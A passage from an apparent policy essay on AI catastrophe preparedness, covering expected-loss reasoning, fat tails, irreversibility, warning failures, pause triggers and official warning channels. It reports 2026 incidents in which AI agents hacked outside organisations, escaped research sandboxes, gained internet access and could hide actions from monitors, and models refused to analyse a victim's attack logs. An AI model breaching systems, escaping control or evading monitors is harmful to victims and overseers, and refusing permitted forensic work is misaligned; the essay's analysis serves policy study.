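At a cost of 1, the policy isn't worthwhile if the catastrophe is fairly unlikely and the preparation works poorly. Redesigning the policy may be easier than finding a better estimate of the probability. For example, if backup systems for hospitals save 0.8 units in ordinary power cuts and software failures, their net cost falls to 0.2. At the panel's 2% probability, they are then just worthwhile if they avert only a tenth of the catastrophic loss. If the ordinary savings exceed the cost, the systems are worthwhile even if the catastrophe never happens.

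This lets people agree on precautions without agreeing on the odds. A sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a specialist who puts it at 20% will probably never agree on a probability, but both could vote for the backup systems. The method has been useful well outside AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), for example, cites a British study that used it to evaluate state support for nuclear programmes.

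The analysts still have to choose which futures to generate and how much loss is tolerable. Expensive preparation will look wasteful if they test probabilities only up to 1%, and essential if they include 50%. Counting the share of futures in which a policy succeeds can also introduce probabilities without the analysts noticing, because it treats every future as equally likely.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

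The expected-loss rule and the tables above assume a single size of catastrophe. Real disasters vary in size, and the average loss depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger.

If disasters become a twentieth as common with each tenfold increase in size, each larger class adds half as much to the average loss as the class below it, and planners can safely ignore the very largest. If they become only a fifth as common, each larger class adds twice as much, and most of the average loss comes from the worst possible disaster. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, whereas adult heights have a thin tail because no adult is ten times as tall as another.

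The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took this to its limit in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in an uncertain future. Write future consumption as a multiple of today's, C = e^y, where y is uncertain. If an extra unit is worth more to poorer people, its expected value, leaving out any discount for delay, is:

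M = E[e^(−ηy)]

Here E means the average over all possible values of y, and η measures how fast the value of a unit rises as people become poorer. If y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, the answer is finite:

M = e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2)

With η = 2, μ = 0 and σ = 0.2, M is about 1.08, so the uncertainty makes the extra unit 8% more valuable.

But people have to estimate σ from a limited number of observations, and allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a distribution with a fatter tail. As y falls towards minus infinity, its probability shrinks like a power of y while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, so M becomes infinite. Taken literally, this result means people today should give up almost everything they have to provide one guaranteed unit for the future. Weitzman called it the "dismal theorem".

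The theorem requires that data stay too scarce to thin the tail of the probability distribution, that consumption could fall to zero, and that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman did not believe the infinite answer, so he used the value people place on their lives to limit how bad the worst outcome could be. He found that the result then depended heavily on the limit. An economist could therefore get almost any answer by changing the limit, which is an assumption about events nobody has observed.

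The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only when the tail is fat enough and people are averse enough to risk. The theorem also implies that society should pay an unlimited amount to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, but no society spends without limit to prevent asteroid impacts. Nordhaus also argued that governments would see the climate worsening and correct their policies before the most extreme outcomes occurred.

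Weitzman's argument about scarce data applies at least as strongly to AI, because there are even fewer observations. But his theorem was about consumption in a warming world, so it can't show that losses from AI have a fat tail, or that any particular AI policy would reduce them. His warning about averages still applies, because if the tail is fat, an analyst who leaves out the most extreme outcomes to simplify the calculation may leave out most of the expected loss. Nordhaus's point about correcting course is weaker for AI than for climate if the harm could arrive within weeks or could not be undone.

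### Losses that cannot be undone

Two losses of the same size can call for different policies if people can recover from only one of them. An irreversible loss removes the chance to learn from it and choose differently, so keeping a choice open has a value of its own. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for environmental damage in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

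Releasing an open-weight AI model is a good example, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a developer can release a model now, for a benefit of 10 units, or spend a year testing it and then release it for a benefit of 9. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it brings no benefit and does 100 units of harm. Testing would reveal the danger.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
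|---|---|---|
| Release now, no recall possible | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 0.95 × 9 | 8.55 |
| Release now, recall possible after 10 units of harm | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 | 9 |

Releasing the model now looks worthwhile on its own, but testing it first is worth almost twice as much. If the developer could recall the model after a small amount of harm, releasing it immediately would be better than waiting. Even an imperfect test would justify the year's delay if it caught at least about a fifth of dangerous models and raised no false alarms.

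Waiting for evidence can therefore either preserve options or remove them. A developer who delays releasing a model can still release it later, but a government that delays preparing may lose the chance to prepare in time. A response that takes 18 months will be too late if the warning comes 12 months before the harm. It is therefore consistent to favour caution about release and haste about preparation.

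Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Repealing a rule that delayed an AI-designed drug cannot bring back a patient who died because of the delay. A company that closes because of compliance costs may never reopen. These losses are usually smaller than a global catastrophe but more likely, and a fair assessment would include them.

### The reasonable worst case

Governments already plan for harms they don't expect to happen. Britain publishes a National Risk Register, based on a classified assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the register is a planning tool, not a prediction.

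For each risk, UK government officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its impact from 1 to 5 and put its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. They consider the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for deliberate attacks, because attackers' abilities and plans change faster.

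The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks. Officials give the highest impact score to a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which they consider 5–25% likely. In their scenario, half the population falls ill. They give a national power cut the same impact score, although they consider it unlikely. Outside experts review the scenarios to guard against groupthink.

AI does not fit easily into this system. The guide classes its evolving impact as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess it separately from sudden emergencies. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* warns that frontier AI may help people design biological weapons. It lists the effect on jobs and the possibility of an arms race as the main longer-term uncertainties about AI. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include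 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the science department's separate AI risk register already included them.

The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register includes several sudden harms that AI could make more likely. Its seven new risks include cyberattacks on data centres, water systems and the police. Officials give the attack on data centres a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The catastrophes in the AI forecasts are far larger.

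Classing AI as a chronic risk makes sense for a gradual loss of human influence, but not for a system that escapes and spreads within hours. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could develop faster and spread wider than the emergencies the government is used to. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

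If officials accepted the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, they could place an AI catastrophe on the register's chart today. The expert panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 and AIRO's estimate of 0.47% each cover a little over four years and fall in the second-lowest likelihood band, 0.2–1%. The impact rating would be the highest possible. But officials might not accept the figures. An official document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists a lack of evidence among the problems that can prevent an assessment, and asks for challenging yet plausible scenarios based on suitable background information. The House of Lords Library describes both the likelihood and the impact of losing control of AI as uncertain.

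When the distribution of harms has a fat tail, excluding extreme scenarios may leave out most of the expected loss. But without some rule for excluding them, a planner could spend the whole budget on the most frightening scenario anyone can describe.

### The asymmetry of costs

Supporters of early action often say that preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two cases in a study for RAND. If AI that can do most valuable work arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s still has its test facilities and technical experts, which are useful anyway.

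However, money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Premature rules can also do damage that is hard to see. They may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, concentrate power by making open-source development harder, and hold back AI tools that defenders need. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued because of a rule. Sarma and colleagues warn that officials may underrate these harms because they are spread out and delayed, while a catastrophe is easy to picture. They add that the argument from asymmetry, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precaution.

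Officials can limit spending by applying the expected-loss rule to each additional measure separately. Suppose the first unit of spending averts 60 units of loss, the second another 10, and the third another 2. The break-even probabilities are then 1.7%, 10% and 50%, so an official who accepts AIRO's 6% should buy only the first. If she considered all three together, they would avert 72 units for a cost of 3 and seem worthwhile at any probability above 4.2%, even though at 6% the second and third would waste money.

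This calculation works only if someone can estimate how much harm each measure would avert. For AI, there is little evidence for such estimates, and a measure's supporters usually supply them. The calculation also fails to limit spending if the loss is large enough. An official who counts all the people who might ever live could multiply every figure by a million, and each of the three measures would pass easily.

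Sarma and colleagues resolve the argument by recommending actions that are useful in many futures, much like Lempert's method. They make an exception for security and safety, where they think policy should assume that dangerous capabilities will arrive at the early end of the plausible range. They think building test facilities too early is much better than facing a dangerous capability without them. This reasoning is convincing for test facilities, but less so for an expensive restriction on what companies may build.

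### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem of unlimited stakes with a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal thinks this is very unlikely, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until, by Pascal's own calculation, the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. Pascal hands it over, although the mugger has given him no reason to believe the promise.

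Critics say that warnings of extinction work like Pascal's mugging, by making the harm so large that no probability is low enough to ignore. This is unfair to most published forecasts. A 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050 is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and people routinely insure against less likely events. It justifies some spending even if we count only people alive today.

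The criticism is stronger against arguments that count all possible future generations. In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom used a figure of 10^16 future lives, which he considered conservative. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then save 10^8 lives on average. Nobody could check whether a project had achieved such a small reduction. A charity could therefore appear more worth funding than any hospital just by claiming one, and a rival could appear better still by claiming a reduction twice as large.

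Each way of refusing the mugger creates another problem. People can ignore any probability below a cutoff such as one in a million, but then they can dismiss a real danger by dividing it into scenarios that each fall below the cutoff. They can put an upper limit on how much any outcome matters, but above that limit they would be indifferent between saving some people and saving many more. They can also demand stronger evidence for larger claims, which is probably the most sensible rule for a public budget but is hard to apply to a danger that may leave no evidence until it is too late.

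### Rival dangers and uncertain numbers

An AI catastrophe is one of several unlikely events that could kill a great many people. Others include pandemics, nuclear war and large volcanic eruptions, and a government can't spend heavily on all of them. So even a planner who accepts the expected-loss rule might fund pandemic defences first, because there is better evidence about how often pandemics occur and what works against them.

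Measures that work against many risks reduce the conflict. Suppose there are ten unrelated dangers, each with a 0.3% chance, and the same emergency capacity would avert 60 units of loss in any of them. If the capacity costs 1 unit, it isn't worth building for one danger, where it averts 0.18 units on average, but it is worth building for all ten, where it averts 1.8. The UK government follows similar reasoning when it plans for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and expert teams for any emergency. The risk of AI catastrophe then adds to the case for capacity that pandemics and floods already justify.

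Critics are largely right that the probabilities are unvalidated guesses, but a government's spending decisions still imply a judgment about them. If it refuses to spend 1 unit to avert a loss of 60, it is acting as if the probability were below 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. If it spends 30, it is acting as if the probability were at least 50%. Publishing the break-even figure is more honest than publishing a single forecast, and arguing about whether the probability is above or below 1 in 60 is easier than agreeing on its exact size.

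### When preparation adds to the danger

Preparation could also make a catastrophe more likely. If one country builds powerful AI to defend itself, its rivals may take this as an attempt to get ahead and respond by speeding up their own work. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of rapid progress can also speed up development by attracting money and talent to the field. According to Cooke, safety measures sometimes encourage managers to work faster and worry less about safety, much as people may take less care of a phone they have insured.

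In the example where preparation costs 1 unit, a 2% chance of catastrophe gives an expected loss of 2 units without preparation. If preparing raises the chance to q, the total becomes 1 + 40q, which exceeds 2 once q is above 2.5%. Preparation would therefore be worse than doing nothing if it raised the chance by more than half a percentage point. If the chance started at 6%, it would have to rise above 12.5%, so this worry matters most when the original chance is small.

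Whether preparation alarms a foreign government depends on the kind of preparation. Backup generators in hospitals are unlikely to, but a secret programme to build the world's most capable hacking model could, even if its purpose is defensive. Governments can reduce the danger by choosing measures that rivals can observe and that give no advantage in an attack, though some useful defensive work, such as searching for software flaws, can't meet that standard.

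### Which measures to start with

Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments that are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline. The table uses their distinction and adds some measures from other sources.

| Measure | If catastrophe is distant or never comes | If catastrophe is near |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts and test facilities in government | Help officials buy and regulate ordinary AI | Essential, but slow to build |
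| Tracking of AI capabilities | Shows which plans are out of date | Gives some warning |
| Backup systems for hospitals, power and payments | Help in ordinary outages | Limit the damage from attacks |
| Outbreak detection and vaccine stocks | Help in natural epidemics | Limit the damage from biological attacks |
| Strict safety requirements for frontier models now | Cost much and may protect large companies from competition | Could prevent the worst outcomes |
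| A halt to training the most capable models | Delays useful products and research | Could buy time for safety work |

It makes sense to begin with the first four, because people who disagree about the danger can support them for different reasons. The last two would do more about loss of control, but they would also waste the most if the fear is mistaken.

A decision to wait can also depend on a timeline. Sarma and colleagues note that a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense if AI changes the labour market over many years, but expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration. If AI replaced workers quickly, a government that had waited would have no way to support them.

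Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the investments they recommend would not mature in time. They advise starting at once and giving priority to whatever governments can do quickly. Governments can also do the cheap parts of an expensive measure early. For example, drafting the rules for a halt and checking whether inspectors could tell if a company had obeyed them cost little compared with stopping an entire industry.

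## From warning to action

Drafting the rules for a halt takes little effort, but when a warning comes, someone still has to decide it is time to use them. Officials have often failed to make that decision about dangers they understood much better than AI.

### Why sound warnings go unheeded

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of intelligence, examined one of the best-known warning failures. By 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and leaders in Washington expected war. But the few signs that pointed to Hawaii arrived among many that pointed elsewhere, such as to Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter called the useful signs signals and the misleading ones noise, and argued that they are much easier to tell apart afterwards. When Washington warned of war in late November, the army's commander in Hawaii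 expected sabotage. He parked his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb.

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, sees a similar problem in the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she recalls a memo from that summer that flagged an unusual number of people of interest at Arizona flight schools. Other officials knew that two al-Qaeda operatives had entered the US. Nobody put these facts together in a way that persuaded leaders to act.

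With AI, too, serious warning signs are hard to separate from noise. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those incidents may be trivial, and an official who reads about all of them has to guess which, if any, could be the start of something worse.

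In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the intelligence usually made the worst mistakes, not the people who collected or analysed it. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 fits the same pattern outside intelligence work. Engineers at a NASA contractor had warned that cold weather could damage the shuttle's seals, but managers launched it anyway.

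Betts also doubted there was a cure. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms, and leaders learn to discount their warnings. Israel mobilised in May 1973 for an attack that didn't come, and its leaders hesitated before the actual attack in October. Better capability tests and incident databases might help with the problem Wohlstetter described, but they won't help much if the people in charge have reasons not to listen.

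Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy collected cases of ignored experts in *Warnings* (2017). One was a Japanese geologist who pointed out in 2009 that a huge tsunami had struck the coast near Fukushima in 869. The nuclear plant's owner had not strengthened its defences when another came in 2011. Clarke and Eddy found that leaders tend to dismiss a warning when nothing like it has happened before, when the subject is too technical for them to judge, or when no one person is responsible for responding. All three apply to AI catastrophe. The book's chapter on AI centres on the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI smarter than people could kill everyone.

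The cases in *Warnings* can't show how often officials should listen to warnings, because Clarke and Eddy chose their historical examples after the disasters had happened. Suppose 100 experts each warn of a different disaster, officials ignore them all, and five are right. A book that selects its cases from past disasters would include some of those five warnings but none of the other 95. Five correct warnings would still be a reason to check all 100 if checking takes few resources, but not to act on every one.

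### How long people took to find out in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 provide some dates for measuring the gap between an event and the response to it.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When others learned of it | Longest known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Public: 15 or 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents: 20 July. Hugging Face learned this: about 21 July | About 12 days |
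| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Apparently someone outside the government | Australian government: 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | Not clear | Public: 30 July | Three to four months |
| OpenAI research model gains internet access | 20 September | OpenAI | Public: by 25 September | 5 days |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. According to Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. It stopped the intrusion and announced it within days, but did not know whose models were responsible or whether a person had directed them. OpenAI's technical report dates its discovery to 20 July. According to James's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (2026), OpenAI reportedly told Hugging Face ten days after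 the weekend of the attack. A second company, Modal Labs, later confirmed that the models had also used a customer's account.

James reports that Hugging Face also had trouble investigating because Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. Safeguards against helping criminals hack can also block victims who are investigating a break-in. Developers could prepare by approving trusted investigators in advance.

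The Australian government took 84 days to learn of the incident at the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. That is the longest delay whose start and end dates are both known exactly. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 60% in that time. A government planning its defences in August would not have known about the June incident in its own systems.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April. The Harvard Gazette gives no dates for the breaches by Google's and Meta's agents.

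Twelve days is how long a victim waited to learn who had attacked it, while the figure for Anthropic is how long the public waited to learn anything. The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because incidents that nobody has noticed yet can't appear in it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

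### The pauses and how they ended

Companies responded to the incidents by stopping some of their own work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

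OpenAI's next pause was broader. After the incident of 20 September, it stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and tightened its limits on internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October.

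This is good evidence that a company can respond to a warning almost at once. An 11-day pause gives the rest of society little time to prepare, since an ability that doubles every four months grows by about 6% in 11 days. But OpenAI paused to repair its own systems. The larger weakness is that OpenAI decided both when to pause and when it had done enough to resume. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. Until then, anyone relying on the announcement of the pause could have believed it was still in effect.

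The same exercise revealed a flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users remained exposed for months.

### Whether AI has a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event would make everyone agree it was time to act on advanced AI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who shared the room with two actors who ignored it.

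Yudkowsky argued that smoke is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that people who see smoke worry about looking foolish if they react. When an alarm sounds, everyone learns at the same moment that it is acceptable to leave. He expected no equivalent signal for artificial general intelligence. He thought some researchers would keep calling it decades away until it was very close, and everyone else could cite them as a reason not to act.

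Several events in 2026 came close to being alarms. On 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI models capable of serious hacking were months from being widely available. In The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, a former intelligence officer could not recall another joint public warning from them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face breach the first security incident he had felt very deeply. He and Amodei have called for slower development. Stephen Casper, of the Belfer Center pre-mortem, told the Harvard Gazette that the year's events had done a lot to provoke a reckoning among the public and policymakers.

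People interpreted the warnings differently. Semafor's *‘The new era is here’* reports that a Google analyst had already said in May that the new era of AI hacking was "here", while the Five Eyes said AI hacking tools were months away from being widely available. Both statements can be true, because criminals can use a tool before it is common, but a hospital manager could easily read them as a disagreement. Outside experts told the agencies that the models were not a wholly new threat, and the agencies' main advice, to fix flaws faster and control who has access, was familiar. In FedScoop's *‘Ruthless prioritization’ needed in face of AI threats, says White House official*, an adviser on the security of government suppliers gives similar advice. Asked about threats from autonomous AI agents, she said the government was "still figuring that out".

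Congress had not agreed on a response by the end of the year either. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* quotes a Democratic committee official who said on 2 December that members of the incoming House majority felt pressure to respond. She cited recent outages at banks and Microsoft, and a nationwide halt to flights. The transportation secretary blamed the halt on a badly configured router. That failure had no known connection to AI, but it may have put as much pressure on politicians to act on AI as the breaches did.

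The events of 2026 mostly concern hacking, so they can't settle Yudkowsky's claim about artificial general intelligence. They do support a narrower version of it, that even striking evidence may not produce agreement among governments. But people can sometimes act without agreement, as OpenAI did when it paused its training and the US government did when it suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. As with fire alarms in buildings, AI developers and governments could also try to decide beforehand what should set off an alarm and how everyone should respond.

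### Automatic triggers and triggers for review

Some triggers start an action automatically, while review triggers only require people to meet and decide what to do. Most proposals for AI use one or the other. Automatic triggers have the longest track record in disaster relief.

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) runs a fund that pays for action before a disaster. A national society writes an Early Action Protocol, which sets out the forecast that counts as a trigger, what staff and volunteers will do, and how much their work will cost. The IFRC reviews and approves the protocol in advance. When the forecast reaches the trigger, the IFRC releases the money without a new appeal to donors.

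Under its cyclone protocol, the Bangladesh Red Crescent acts on a forecast, about 30 hours ahead, of winds above 125 kilometres an hour and damage to more than a quarter of the weaker houses. Volunteers then help people reach shelters with their animals and belongings, and hand out food and water. If the cyclone turns away, the society has spent some money and people have made an unnecessary journey.

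Bangladesh can check a cyclone threshold against its record of past cyclones, but AI has no comparable record. Cyclone forecasters also have no financial interest in whether the trigger is met, and most of the early actions are cheap and easy to reverse. By contrast, halting the release of a frontier model could cost its developer a great deal, and the developer often runs the tests that would trigger the halt.

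Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise against treating AI indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams, mastered tests designed to stay hard for years, and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are also hard to specify in advance, people dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The team prefers indicators that prompt planners to reassess their policies. For example, if AI systems automated more than half of AI research, planners should revisit any policy that assumes slow progress.

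METR's three conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the team is right to worry about thresholds. But the evidence from past milestones is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tied a policy to AI passing a bar exam. The lack of a response therefore doesn't show that a trip wire would have failed, and it is what we would expect if governments need to commit in advance.

Company pledges are a better test of voluntary triggers, and the evidence from them so far is unfavorable. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

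A reasonable argument for this change is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from companies that care less about safety. Anthropic also paused some work in August without the old pledge. But a pledge is most useful when it is hard to keep, and pausing hurts a company most in a close race. The IFRC avoids this problem by controlling the fund itself, so a national society can't cancel its trigger and spend the money on something else. An AI trigger would be more credible if a regulator had the power to use it, or if the same trigger bound competing companies.

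Governments could also combine the two kinds of trigger. Suppose regulators need two days to check a test result, 21 to debate it and five to carry out a decision. A review trigger would take 28 days, while an automatic one would take seven because it skips the debate. But if only about a third of alarms are real, as in the earlier testing example, an automatic ban would usually be a mistake. A regulator could instead impose an automatic 14-day hold on the model's release and use that time to decide whether to extend it. For every real danger, there would be about two false alarms, which would together cause 28 days of needless delay.

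A short hold also changes what happens if leaders do nothing. Under a review trigger, the model stays on sale if the committee can't agree, whereas a hold keeps it off the market for two weeks even if the committee never meets. This gives some protection against the leaders Betts described, but only while the hold lasts.

### Official channels for a warning

Governments have set up or proposed several ways for a warning about AI to reach someone with the power to act.

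| Channel | Who would warn | Who would decide | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU alerts under Article 90 of the AI Act | A panel of independent experts | European Commission | None known |
| US–China incident channel | Either government | Each government | None known |
| US early access to frontier models | Developers, voluntarily, and US agencies | US government | Rules reportedly complete but not published |
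| Weekly US AI risks council | Companies and intelligence agencies | A senior White House official | Still a proposal |

The EU's channel has the clearest rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. It must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the developer. It needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the detailed rules. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* puts the panel at 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes.

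An alert triggers a review. The Commission may then ask for documents, evaluate the model, or require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but Article 90 mandates none of these steps and sets no deadline. The majority rule should prevent frivolous alerts, but it could delay a sound one if only a few members understand the danger. People with inside knowledge can use other EU channels, including a confidential whistleblower tool.

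The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel was in place when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No alert from the panel seems to have become public.

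The United States announced its incident channel with China on 25 September, after a summit between the two presidents. The two governments also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station, officials in Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it. But American officials could only explain the incident if they knew about it. For a week after the Hugging Face breach, even OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible.

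In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would detect and respond to three AI emergencies: a system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. In their first scenario, some employees of an AI company see the danger coming but don't know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Their proposals include a hotline with trained staff, regular government interviews with AI company employees, inspectors inside the companies, and a dedicated emergency unit. They also call for written response plans with triggers, and for drills to test the plans. At the time, the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks.

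Since then the government has set up some of the necessary processes. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to The Cipher Brief, the order directs CISA and the National Security Agency to measure the hacking ability of frontier models in classified tests, and asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. A White House official said that agencies had finished the framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline, but its text was not public when *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, described it. Access is voluntary, so it depends on the cooperation of the companies the government most needs to check.

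CISA, which would help lead the response to a large cyberattack, also lost a third of its staff in the first five months of Trump's second term and still had no permanent director in May 2026, according to Semafor. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a national plan to deal with AI-enabled hacking by the start of July. In December, the committee official quoted by MeriTalk said that House Democrats would try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and speed up the hiring of security staff. She said it is hard to win support for such spending because politicians like to show voters what they have paid for, which is difficult with something like a software licence.

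Easterly's proposal, published in August, is meant to connect the warnings. Every week, technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what the government should do now if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official with the authority to order more tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

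The proposal addresses both failures that Wohlstetter and Betts described, because the council would sort the signals and a named person would have to decide. Easterly thinks it would need no new agency or law, and points out that rival companies already shared threat information with CISA through a group she helped build. However, the companies would still choose much of what the council saw, and the White House official could ignore its advice.

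A council that met every Wednesday would not have met during the Hugging Face breach, which began on a Thursday and ended the following Monday. But at its next meeting, on 15 July, officials could have asked every AI company in the room to check whether its own agents were responsible. OpenAI might then have found the answer before 20 July.

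## What the catastrophic framing leaves out

Hotlines, expert alerts and weekly councils work best when there is an event to report. Some harms from AI may build up over years without any such event, and critics think the catastrophic framing leads people to overlook them. Critics also object that a small group decided what counts as a catastrophe, that much of the argument is speculation, and that predictions of powerful AI may help bring it about.

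### Risks that creep

Kuhlemann (2019), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Nathaniel Cooke's forum post, *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting*, describes sexy risks as neat to analyse and centred on technology, and unsexy ones as growing gradually out of people's behaviour. In a recorded talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Kuhlemann says that sexy risks get more resources and air time. People tend to neglect unsexy risks, play them down or treat them as some other kind of problem. She blames this partly on complexity and partly on "creep", in which people come to see a worsening situation as normal because each year is only slightly worse than the last.

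Kuhlemann's main example of an unsexy risk is overpopulation, but the distinction is useful even to people who doubt that example. A machine takeover is a sexy risk, whereas the slow transfer of decisions from people to software is an unsexy one.

An alarm designed to detect sudden change can miss gradual change. Suppose officials decide 90% of a country's welfare claims, and their share falls by four points a year as AI takes over. An agency that raises the alarm only when the share drops by five points in a single year will never raise it, even though the share is down to 30% after 15 years. If the agency instead raises the alarm when the share reaches 70%, it will act after five years. An alarm for a slow risk therefore needs a fixed starting point, and somebody has to keep measuring through several changes of government.

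### How small harms could add up

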